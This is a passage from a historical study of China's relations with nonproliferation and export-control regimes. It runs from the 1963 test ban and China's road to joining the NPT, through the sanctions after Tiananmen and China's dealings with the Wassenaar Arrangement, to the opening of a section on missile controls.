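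The Americans continued to consider using force, even without Soviet help. On 31 July, the day of the Chinese statement, a Pentagon official secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, visited Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. American analysts mistakenly believed that Baotou had a plutonium reactor. China was making its first bomb from uranium.

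The Joint Chiefs completed a plan for attacking China in December 1963, so the planning was serious, although McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later described the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Kennedy's intent is harder to judge, because he had died in November without ordering anything. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the balance of power in Asia, that China wanted one mainly to deter attack, and that an American strike would delay it by perhaps four or five years. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador once more and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

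Robert Johnson also considered whether arms control could justify an attack. He thought world opinion might accept one if China was openly violating worldwide agreements on non-proliferation and the production of nuclear material. He did not expect much from the idea, because China would probably test a weapon before anyone could negotiate such agreements. Still, if a Chinese official suspected that a treaty might serve as a pretext for force, an American planner had considered that possibility in writing.

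### Fallout and the countries that signed

Kennedy's remark to the council is good evidence of what he wanted from the treaty in January 1963, but it cannot explain why governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, when China's programme had barely begun. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive dust over people far from any test site, and protest against this fallout had made testing a political issue in many countries. An American government study of 2001, cited by the National Security Archive, tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Eisenhower was personally interested in a halt, although his advisers disagreed. The City of Hiroshima's *Peace Declaration (1963)*, issued on the eighteenth anniversary of the bombing, was mainly about the treaty. It welcomed the treaty but admitted that fundamental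 problems remained unsolved.

China's counter-proposal would also have ended fallout, but only as part of a bargain that was not available. In a reply of September 1963, the Soviet government granted that a ban on all tests would have been better and full disarmament better still, but defended the treaty as a step towards both (Marxists Internet Archive, 1963). Each side turned out to be partly right. Fallout dropped sharply, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

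Most states without the bomb preferred the partial ban to nothing. The State Department expected more than 100 signatures, and India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Indonesia, all leading members of the non-aligned movement, signed within weeks. Zhou lobbied against the treaty, warning a Kenyan delegation in September that it would allow nuclear blackmail of smaller countries, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963). Beijing also asked Pakistan, a friendly government, to stay out or at least attach conditions. The Pakistani ambassador replied that staying out would be legally and technically difficult, according to a record in the same archive, and Pakistan signed.

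Countries with no plans for a bomb gave up nothing by joining and benefited from less fallout, so their signatures do not refute the charge that the treaty protected a nuclear monopoly. India is a better test, because it was bound by the treaty and still set off its first nuclear device in 1974, underground, where the treaty allowed tests. The ban had made it harder for latecomers to develop nuclear weapons, but not impossible.

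### From the first Chinese test to the end of atmospheric testing

China exploded its first nuclear device at Lop Nur on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after the three powers concluded the treaty. American aircraft flying from Japan collected the debris on more than thirty sorties, and the analysis surprised officials in Washington, who had expected the device to use plutonium. Nothing in the American or Chinese record suggests that the treaty delayed the test. The treaty remained in force afterwards, although Kennedy had told the British prime minister that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested.

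In its statement that day, the Chinese government again called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964). It said that American threats had forced it to build the bomb and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Part of this explanation matched Robert Johnson's judgment a year earlier that China wanted the bomb mainly as a deterrent.

China conducted its second nuclear test on 14 May 1965, according to Peking Review (1965), and tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Because it had not signed the treaty, it was free to test in the atmosphere, and it did so more than twenty times. It first tested underground in 1969.

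Beijing also cited the treaty as a precedent in 1971, when it rejected a Soviet proposal for a conference of the five nuclear powers. In its statement, which is in United Nations records, it used the agreement of July 1963 as evidence that a few nuclear powers could not settle disarmament among themselves. China made this argument even though it was by then one of the five and Moscow had invited it to take part.

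China's last atmospheric test took place in October 1980. On 21 March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China would conduct no more. China never signed the 1963 treaty, but from then on it followed the treaty's terms. Like the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain when they wrote the treaty, China could now get the data it needed from underground tests, which it continued for another ten years.

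## From denouncing to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968–1992

China was still attacking the 1963 test ban when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the NPT on 1 July 1968. It denounced the new treaty too and stayed out for almost twenty-four years, although it had much less to fear from the NPT than from the test ban. China could have joined at any time as a nuclear-weapon state and kept its bombs, while nearly every other government had to promise never to have any.

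### The bargain, article by article

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), forbids members that already have nuclear weapons to hand them, or control over them, to anyone. These members also may not help a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them. The Soviet promise of 1957 to give China a sample bomb would have broken this article. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

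Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections and accounting, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept safeguards, but no member may export nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing or producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

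Article IV sets out what countries without the bomb get in return for not acquiring it. It affirms the "inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V promises countries without the bomb cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which some engineers then hoped to use to dig harbours and canals.

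Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. In practice the duty falls on the few members with nuclear weapons, and its only deadline is "an early date". The inspection duties are much more exact. When the treaty took effect, members without nuclear weapons had 180 days to start negotiating a safeguards agreement and then eighteen months to bring it into force.

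Article IX counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so a little over two years before that date. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it has never joined. Changing the date would require an amendment, which every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must approve under Article VIII.

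### A critic with a reserved seat

Beijing called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory, though the discrimination favoured China, which qualified as a nuclear-weapon state without anyone's consent. Had China joined in 1968, it would have kept its arsenal, remained free to test and gained a veto over amendments. In exchange, it would have had to refrain from helping other countries get the bomb, attach safeguards to its nuclear exports and negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

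A cynical reading is that China wanted credit for opposing the treaty and lost nothing by it, since nobody could take its bombs away. Another possibility is that Chinese leaders, who had recently been the target of such an arrangement, objected on principle. Some other governments also withheld support. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Beijing had no vote, because the government in Taipei held China's seat until 1971. In the roll call that the IAEA printed, Cuba, Tanzania, Zambia and Albania, then China's closest ally, voted against, while France, India, Brazil and Argentina abstained. But Egypt, Syria, Sudan and Yugoslavia voted in favour, so China had much less support among the poorer countries than its claim to speak for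 them implied.

### What Beijing objected to

China accused the nuclear powers of seeking a monopoly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, the Chinese government said that the test ban "tried to consolidate the nuclear monopoly held by the three nuclear powers" (Wilson Center Digital Archive). On 21 June 1968, nine days after the UN vote on the treaty, Peking Review (1968) carried an article titled "Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union", under the authoritative "Commentator" byline of *People's Daily*.

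Beijing called the NPT a "fraud", the word it had used for the test ban. This time it accused only the two superpowers and not Britain, which fitted Chinese foreign policy when Beijing regarded both as enemies. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, describes this opposition as part of a diplomacy against hegemony, in which China sided with the Third World. The view lasted through the next decade. Zhu (2019), a Chinese professor of international law writing for a state broadcaster, says in *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* that China regarded the treaty in the 1970s as a conspiracy by the two superpowers to keep others from getting nuclear weapons. By then China had a hydrogen bomb, so it was part of any nuclear monopoly that remained.

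Beijing also objected that the treaty's duties were unequal. Article III's plainly were, and the loosely worded Article VI did not correct the imbalance. *China's Interface with the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, says Beijing also feared that the nuclear powers would use control over nuclear trade to hold back the economies of countries without the bomb. The drafters had evidently heard something like this economic version of the entrenchment claim, because Article III requires inspectors to avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of members. But the clause could only state an intention, and exporters still decided whether nuclear trade stayed open.

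China's third complaint, Zhu notes, was that the treaty contained no pledge by nuclear-weapon states not to use their weapons, or threaten to use them, against countries without them. The preamble only recalls the general ban on force in the UN Charter. China had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so such a pledge would have placed no new limits on China while binding the two powers it feared. The demand was convenient for China, but a country without nuclear weapons could fully share it.

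Sha Zukang, who later became China's ambassador for disarmament, recalled another objection in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), which was that other governments had negotiated the NPT before the People's Republic entered the United Nations. "Why should we join?" he asked, describing the attitude of the time. He said that China had lived under Western sanctions for more than three decades and was "history sensitive" as a result. He also described the Chinese bomb as a response to nuclear threats during the Korean War, in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, and later from the Soviet Union under Leonid Brezhnev.

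Sha's statement is the clearest first-hand account of the embargo shaping how Chinese officials saw a treaty it had no legal connection to. But he made it in 2016, long after the sanctions and the treaty had become part of the same familiar national story.

### From the IAEA to accession, 1984–1992

Chinese officials were at first suspicious of the IAEA as well. Sha said they saw it as a "watchdog" for the interests of developed countries. China nevertheless joined the agency in 1984, and over the next seven years it accepted one nuclear agreement after another. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives these dates:

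- February 1987: China signs two protocols to the treaty that makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone, and it ratifies them in October 1988
- September 1988: China signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which takes effect a year later
- February 1989: China joins the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material
- February 1991: China joins the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the seabed

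China's safeguards agreement reflects its status as one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *China* classes the agreement as a "voluntary offer", under which a nuclear-weapon state chooses the sites it opens to inspection. By 2026 China had offered thirty facilities.

On 10 August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided "in principle" to sign the NPT. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*, Li said the aim was to promote the "comprehensive prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons. This was China's disarmament slogan of 1963, and Li did not explain how joining a treaty that let five states keep their weapons would achieve it. A Foreign Ministry spokesman added that China would attach no conditions. China's legislature approved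 the decision on 29 December, and China acceded to the treaty on 9 March 1992.

China joined as a full member, but Sha recalled that it issued "a statement of reservations" when it acceded. He said many people in China felt, "rightly or wrongly", that the treaty was discriminatory, fell short of general disarmament, did not mention a promise against first use, and involved "a small imbalance in responsibilities" in favour of nuclear-weapon states. The statement is consistent with the spokesman's promise if it recorded these familiar criticisms without limiting any obligation.

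In the interview, Sha dates the accession to 1993, but it took place on 9 March 1992. UK Parliament's *nuclear non proliferation treaty* (1992) confirms the date in a British minister's list of that year's new members, and Britain is one of the three governments that receive the formal documents. Sha also dates China's entry into the IAEA to 1980, four years too early. His memory is therefore a poor guide to dates and sequence, but it may be more reliable on the arguments, many of which he made himself.

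China's position changed quickly after it joined the treaty. On 23 September 1992 the United States hosted a dinner for the five nuclear-weapon states, according to a US government memorandum, *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States* (Burk 1992). The Americans, British and Russians briefed China and France on plans for the 1995 conference that would decide the treaty's future. France had joined the treaty only seven weeks before the dinner.

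### Why China changed its mind

Any explanation has to cover both the slow approach after 1984 and the choice of August 1991 for the announcement.

Damage to China's reputation helps explain why it agreed to join the NPT when it did. In June 1989 the army had killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing, and Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since then. Japan had long urged countries outside the NPT to join. The United States also wanted China to join, and had sent a senior official, Reginald Bartholomew, to Beijing in June 1991 largely to press for it. Joining was a concession that pleased both governments and left China's arsenal intact. The Takshashila Institution counts the need to rebuild China's image among the causes. But China had joined the IAEA, signed the South Pacific protocols, accepted safeguards and joined the convention on physical protection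 before June 1989, so the killings cannot have started China's move toward the treaty.

Zhan, a professor at Northeast Normal University, also explains the accession by China's international standing, but says that standing rose after the Cold War and arms control became a field in which China dealt with the other major powers. The other account, of a government trying to repair its reputation after a massacre, is nearly the opposite. The two are compatible if Chinese leaders expected China to matter more and therefore saw isolation as more damaging. Zhan's explanation fits the accession better than the steps of the 1980s, which China took before the Cold War ended.

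France had announced earlier in 1991 that it would sign, which left China as the only recognised nuclear power that had not agreed to join. South Africa joined on 10 July, a month before Li spoke. It would have been awkward for Beijing to keep calling the NPT a superpower plot after France, which had refused to join for just as long, had changed its position. This explanation rests on little more than the order of events. France did not complete its own accession until 3 August 1992, five months after China, and Sha did not mention the French decision when the interviewer asked him how China had become a supporter of the treaty.

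China also had a security interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. Sha said of the debate in 1995 that proliferation was in nobody's interest, "certainly not a nuclear-weapon state's". China borders India and North Korea, but India's nuclear test had given it the same reason to join in 1974, and it did not join until 1992. Asked whether the exposure of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 had affected Chinese trust in the treaty, Sha could not remember it mattering much. The security motive is plausible but poorly documented, perhaps partly because a government that had spent years denouncing the nuclear monopoly would not want to admit that it benefited from one.

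The last explanation is learning. Deng Xiaoping's opening to the world put Chinese diplomats and scientists in regular contact with foreign arms control specialists, and some of the Chinese came to think differently about treaties. Sha, who moved into disarmament work in the mid-1980s, is an example. He describes later arguments in Beijing between "old school" and "new school" views. He credits the IAEA with helping the young Chinese nuclear industry meet technical standards, which gave officials a practical reason to stop seeing the agency as a Western watchdog. He also remembers watching the superpowers sign one agreement after another and concluding that China, as a big country, "should at least show our willingness".

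Learning fits the gradual approach of the 1980s better than the other explanations do, while 1989, the French announcement and American lobbying do more to explain why China joined in the month it did. It is hard to be more exact without Chinese records. Sha belonged to the group whose influence is in question, and people in that position tend to overestimate how persuasive they were. None of the explanations requires Beijing to have decided that the treaty was fair. Article IX classed China as a nuclear-weapon state, so joining required little of it, and a non-nuclear-weapon state would have needed far stronger reasons to join.

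### The 1995 debate in Beijing

The treaty's original term was twenty-five years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Sha was the working head of the Chinese delegation to the 1995 conference in New York, and in 2016 he described what he said he was revealing for the first time. He had worked with American diplomats for almost three years towards an indefinite extension, but learned just as the conference was beginning that his government had decided to support an extension of only twenty-five years.

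The case for extending the NPT by only twenty-five years came from the non-aligned movement, a group of mostly developing countries. They argued that the treaty justified the five powers' possession of nuclear weapons, so extending it indefinitely would let them keep the weapons forever, and that developed countries had failed to deliver the promised help with nuclear energy. By Sha's account, these arguments had prevailed in Beijing, even though China was one of the five and would have benefited from an indefinite extension.

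Sha tried to reverse the decision. He told his superiors that many of the governments sponsoring an indefinite extension were developing countries friendly to China, and that China should not work against their wishes. He also argued that a fixed term might encourage states to spend twenty-five years preparing to build a bomb legally, and that the proposal already had more than ninety sponsors among the treaty's 178 members, enough to pass without China. He says that Beijing then changed its position. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

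Sha's own account is the only source for his part in this. A Los Angeles Times editorial from the time, *Keeping the Nuclear Genie in the Bottle*, does say that China "has sent uncertain signals about its policy" on extension, while Britain, France and Russia backed the American position. If Sha's account is broadly right, the arms control specialists had influence in 1995 but could not take it for granted, and three years of membership had not settled the argument about fairness. He says his most effective points were about friendship with developing countries and the vote count.

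Sha recalled with some humour that developing countries regarded all five nuclear powers as "bad guys", and that the Chinese tried to prove they were the better ones. He was astonished when the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, suggested that China set an example by disarming first.

### What Beijing says of the treaty now

Chinese officials once called the NPT a fraud, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) describes it as "the cornerstone of the international nuclear non-proliferation regime", which is still the standard phrase. The treaty's eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and ended without an agreed final document. Xinhua's *China says upholding non-proliferation treaty serves common interests of all* (2026) reports that on the last day Ambassador Shen Jian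 said upholding the treaty served the common interests of all members. He also called it an indispensable pillar of the post-war security order, although his government had no seat at the United Nations in 1968.

China still uses its old vocabulary, but for other purposes. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report to the conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), says that China developed nuclear weapons partly to "break the nuclear monopoly". At the conference, the Chinese delegation accused the United States of strengthening its own nuclear monopoly, according to Global Times' *China will not accept US' hypocritical approach* (2026). China also still demands a pledge against use. All five powers gave assurances to members without nuclear weapons in April 1995, and China's were unconditional, but it wants a binding treaty and submitted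 a paper calling for one in 2024.

China's complaint about unequal duties has changed the most. The ministry now argues that the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, must cut first, and that it is "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join their talks. Critics have begun to apply Article VI to China. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 500 Chinese warheads at the start of 2024, described the build-up as dramatic and urged Beijing to meet its obligation to negotiate.

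In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons altogether, much as Zhou Enlai had proposed in 1963. China did not take part in the negotiations. In 2023, it told the UN that it endorsed the new treaty's purposes but that the approach was "divorced from the international security reality".

Beijing now directs its criticism at how other governments apply the NPT. Global Times' *China calls for high vigilance against Japan's negative moves* (2026) reported that Shen objected at the review conference to American nuclear weapons on allied soil and to the transfer of nuclear material for Australian submarines, and warned of "friendly" proliferation. On 16 October 2026 his successor in such debates, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that double standards were the greatest challenge to the non-proliferation regime. According to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address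 risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), he added that non-proliferation efforts should not undermine developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy. This is one of China's oldest arguments, and China can now cite Article IV of the treaty, which contains that right, to support it.

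## Sanctions after Tiananmen and exclusion from the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1989–2026

By the time of the Tiananmen killings in June 1989, several CoCom members were supplying China's army. Washington had opened its government-to-government arms sales programme to China in 1984. *Western Arms Exports to China*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also sold China large amounts of defence equipment during the 1980s (Bräuner, Bromley and Duchâtel, 2015). Western countries stopped selling China complete weapons after the killings, but a good deal of other trade continued.

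### What Washington and the Europeans cut off

President George H. W. Bush immediately suspended arms sales, military exchanges, high-level visits and American support for loans to China from international lenders. He also stopped export licences for satellites, munitions and crime-control equipment such as handcuffs. In 1990 Congress put these measures into law and also suspended nuclear cooperation, under section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The twelve members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, acted through a declaration their leaders issued in Madrid on 27 June 1989.

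| Cut off in 1989–90 | Legal instrument | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| American arms | Section 902, plus general US powers over arms exports | Ban in force in 2016 |
| American crime-control equipment | Section 902 | Restrictions in force in 2016 |
| American satellites for launch in China | Section 902 | Presidents waived the ban case by case; the State Department stopped processing licences in February 2000 |
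| American nuclear cooperation | Section 902 | President Clinton cleared the way for it in 1998 |
| European arms | Madrid declaration | Embargo still in force |
| European ministerial contacts and new cooperation projects | Madrid declaration | Restored by the time of the 2004–05 debate on the embargo |

Under the American law, a president could end the sanctions by reporting that China had made progress on political reform, for instance by lifting martial law, releasing political prisoners and no longer jamming Voice of America broadcasts. He could also find that resuming the trade was in the national interest, as Bush and Clinton both did for satellites. By August 2016 only two of the sanctions were left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China: Economic Sanctions* (2016). One restricted licences for munitions and crime-control equipment. The other denied American companies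 in China political risk insurance and project finance from a government agency.

The same report distinguishes sanctions, which are meant to change a government's behaviour, from export controls, which have no such aim but can seem the same to the buyer. Most of the limits on China's access to civilian technology after 1989 were export controls. In 2016 the general policy was still to approve sales for civilian use, but a 2007 rule barred nine categories of goods, including some machine tools and fast computers, if they were meant for military use in China. These controls did not depend on the Tiananmen law, so they would not lapse if China met the law's conditions.

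### The European embargo

The European embargo consists of a few words in the Madrid declaration, which calls for "an embargo on trade in arms with China". In testimony to the US Senate, *The Lifting of the EU Arms Embargo on China*, Grimmett (2005) noted that the declaration has no list of weapons, no exceptions and no review clause. European embargoes since late 1993 have rested on decisions that bind the member states. The one on Burma, for example, covers spare parts, maintenance and technical help. The embargo on China has never had such a decision behind it. In a note to the European Council's *Madrid Declaration of June 27, 1989* (1989), a US congressional commission argues that no European government can use the declaration effectively to stop another's sales. The Government of Sweden's *Sanctions against China* still says that each member state interprets the term "arms embargo"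 under its own law.

Britain took the 1989 European arms embargo to cover lethal weapons, military aircraft, warships, armoured vehicles and equipment for internal repression, and France read it similarly. Both could therefore still license exports of radar, engines and electronics. EU governments approved arms export licences for China worth €210 million in 2002 and €416 million in 2003. France accounted for €172 million of the 2003 total, Italy for €127 million, Britain for €112 million and Germany for only €1 million. More than half the French figure was military electronics. These figures cover licences, not deliveries, and exclude dual-use goods. Many Chinese submarines have German engines or French sonar, and China builds helicopters with French technology.

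The embargo still had some effect. No member state sold China a complete weapon system, and Bräuner and colleagues found that export restrictions had kept China from obtaining several important European technologies. China bought much of what it needed from Russia instead, and some from Israel and Ukraine.

### The attempt to lift it

France and Germany pushed to end the European arms embargo in a debate that Brown, in *Anything But Arms?*, dates from late 2003 to mid-2005. By then the embargo was the last of Europe's 1989 sanctions, according to the Foreign Policy Centre's *The 1989 China Arms Ban*. Beijing regarded it as a diplomatic insult as well as an obstacle to buying technology. The plan was to strengthen other European controls before lifting it, including the 1998 code of conduct on arms exports. The code has eight criteria, among them human rights and regional peace, and a government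 that wants to make a sale another member has refused must consult that member. But the code is not legally binding, and Grimmett complained that it leaves every decision to the exporting state.

The US Congress, Japan, the European Parliament and the German parliament opposed lifting the embargo. Washington threatened sanctions against European defence companies that did business with China. Then in March 2005 China adopted its Anti-Secession Law, which warned of a possible use of force against Taiwan. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Poor PRC Human Rights Record and Recent Anti-Secession Law Influence Debate* (2005) reported that reactions to the law had increased the pressure to keep the embargo. American opposition was strong before the law passed, so the law alone cannot explain why the embargo stayed, but it allowed hesitant European governments to retreat without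 appearing to give in to Washington.

In January 2006 the Congressional Research Service reported that many observers thought the end of the embargo was only a matter of time. They were wrong, and by 2015 France, Germany and Britain all opposed lifting it. China lobbied to have it lifted until 2012, then stopped doing so in public under Xi Jinping, when its arms industry had less need for complete foreign weapons.

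The Europeans imposed the embargo over human rights, but by 2015 Bräuner and colleagues thought the main obstacle to ending it was the risk of war in East Asia. European governments had also never agreed on what China would have to do to get it lifted. This is fairly good evidence for a Chinese suspicion that restrictions adopted over one grievance will stay in place for strategic reasons.

Some Chinese experts explicitly describe Western hostility to their army's modernisation as continuous from CHINCOM and CoCom to the embargoes of 1989. Bräuner and colleagues cite a 2010 article in a Chinese weapons magazine, *Ordnance Knowledge*, as an example. But that hostility was interrupted for about ten years in the 1980s, when Western governments were helping the army to modernise.

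### How Wassenaar differs from CoCom

Russia and Ukraine were among the 33 founding members of the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, although CoCom had been set up to keep technology from them. The arrangement now has 42 members, the most recent being India, which joined at the end of 2017. Members keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods, including special materials, electronics, lasers and aircraft engines.

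CoCom's members could veto one another's sales, but each Wassenaar member decides for itself what to export. Members report their arms transfers, and their sales and refusals of dual-use goods, to one another, but any member can still sell what others have refused to sell. *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, by the American think tank CSIS, likewise describes Wassenaar as having common lists and shared information but no veto. Admitting a new member requires consensus, so any existing member can block an applicant.

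In the founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the members promise not to target any country or group of countries and not to obstruct genuine civilian trade. The preceding paragraph is less neutral, providing for cooperation to keep sensitive goods from military users if "the behaviour of a state is, or becomes, a cause for serious concern". It names no state, and each member can form its own view of which ones are meant.

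Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement disagreed about whether China was a target. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, Senator Fred Thompson complained that America's allies disagreed with it about China as well as about "rogue nations". William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that some members did not regard China as a target and wanted it to join. He said the group's most advanced industrial economies saw China as an important market and intended to supply it. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a South China Morning Post article that recounts the hearing, also reports that the prevailing view in China is that the group is hostile and humiliating.

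### Did China ever apply?

A diplomatic source in Vienna told the newspaper that China had "never actually applied for membership". Pan's *Looking In and Looking Out* (2018) gives a different history, in which China was willing to join at several points but members did not accept it because it could not meet the requirements. Pan writes that China grew frustrated by repeated failures and lost interest as its own industry advanced.

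Both accounts can be true if Chinese officials sounded out members informally and stopped when the answers were discouraging. Chinese documents support the diplomat on whether China formally applied. *China's Export Controls*, a 2021 government white paper published by China Daily, records an official application to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but only communication and dialogue with Wassenaar. The 2004 application failed. The Star cites a 2015 report by Saferworld, a non-governmental organisation, which found a sense among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to approach Wassenaar until the missile regime had admitted it.

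A new member must make and export the relevant goods, have effective national controls and win the consent of all existing members. China clearly meets the first condition. In 2000 Reinsch thought it fell well short of international norms on arms sales and proliferation. China has since passed much stricter export laws, so the need for consent is probably now the larger obstacle. The source in Vienna mentioned Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan as members that might disagree about a Chinese application. "Exclusion" is a slightly loose word, because nobody turned down a formal request, but China had good reason to expect that at least one member would block one.

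*The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists five rounds of dialogue between China and the arrangement, in April 2004, May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008. They covered the principles of export control, the control lists and each side's experience of enforcement. Chinese officials have attended briefings since then. These contacts did not lead to membership or give China a say in what goes on the lists, but they probably influenced Chinese law. In 2024 China's Ministry of Justice stated that some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list, and SIPRI has found that reforms of the Chinese lists brought them closer to Wassenaar's. The arrangement's members want this because a non-member that applies the same controls cannot undercut them.

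### The Dutch lithography machine

Chinese commentators often say that the Wassenaar Arrangement simply continues CoCom. American specialists such as Wolf and Weinstein also call it CoCom's successor, but the important question is whether it affects Chinese purchases in the same way.

In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. The machine prints the finest circuit patterns on advanced chips. It is on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed an export licence from the Dutch government. The American government campaigned to stop the Netherlands from granting one, according to a 2020 Reuters report, and the machine never went to China.

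An American delegate in Paris could have vetoed the sale under CoCom, but Washington had no such vote under Wassenaar and had to persuade the Dutch, who could lawfully have approved the licence. The result for SMIC was the same. The common list also helped Washington, because without a licence requirement the Dutch would have had no decision to influence. The case therefore supports the Chinese charge as to the outcome, but it does not show that the arrangement itself refused anything. ASML's position was also unusual, because no other company sold such machines and SMIC had no alternative supplier. One government's refusal achieved much less where several members made competing products, as they did for much of the equipment licensed in Europe in 2003.

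Official Chinese criticism is more careful than the popular kind. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), a submission to the United Nations, acknowledges that Wassenaar and the three other supplier regimes are important to non-proliferation. It treats CoCom as something Wassenaar could become, objecting that "certain countries are trying to remodel existing regimes into a new COCOM". It cites the promise in Wassenaar's founding text not to target any state as an argument against this change, and urges the other members to resist it. It also asks the regimes to admit all interested and eligible countries and to explain new controls to outsiders.

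### Deadlock since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western members tried to cut off its supply of the goods on the control lists. Under the consensus rule, they still needed Russia's agreement to change those lists. CSIS judges that Russia's membership makes agreement on new controls "probably impossible". Members that want to restrict dual-use sales to Russia have had to find a legal basis outside the arrangement.

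Several American specialists concluded that willing states should act without the rest. In testimony to a congressional commission in 2022, Weinstein called for a new regime, alongside the four existing ones, to use export controls for purposes "beyond nonproliferation". CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime* describes a wave of proposals for controls among smaller groups, such as the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) or the countries that make semiconductors, and attributes them to allies' growing concern about technology transfer to China. According to China-US Focus, supporters of a new regime also argue that controls by one country alone push buyers towards other suppliers, and that the existing regimes cannot deal with China's policy of merging civilian and military industry. Japan and the Netherlands moved in this direction in 2023, when they brought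 in national controls on chip-making equipment after the American chip rules of October 2022.

These smaller groupings resemble CoCom more than Wassenaar ever has. Their membership is closed, their advocates name China as the concern, and the participants control most of the supply of chip-making equipment. They lack CoCom's committee and its veto, so each government can change its position. The Chinese warning about a "new COCOM" dates from April 2022, before the chip rules, and fits what followed better than it fits Wassenaar.

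China still keeps in contact with Wassenaar. A November 2025 white paper, published by China Daily, encourages Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group to "maintain their technical nature." China's industry may do more than its diplomats to change Wassenaar's control lists. When members decide whether to keep controlling an item, they consider whether it is available from countries outside the group, and China now makes a growing share of the semiconductors, drones and quantum components that the lists cover.

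## Missile sanctions and the Yinhe inspection, 1987–2004

Washington tried to stop China from selling missiles, whereas CoCom and Wassenaar concerned goods that China wanted to buy and other governments would not sell. In the late 1980s China sold Saudi Arabia a missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres, and it was developing shorter-range missiles for export. No treaty forbade these sales, so the United States relied on the guidelines of a supplier regime that China had not joined and on an American law that punished foreign companies for breaching them.

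### The 300-kilometre threshold

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in April 1987. Its 35 members include most of the main missile manufacturers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The strictest controls apply to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. According to Wolfsthal's *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (1994), the founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles able to carry a nuclear warhead. They based the range on the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, and the weight on an intelligence estimate that a first-generation nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kilograms.

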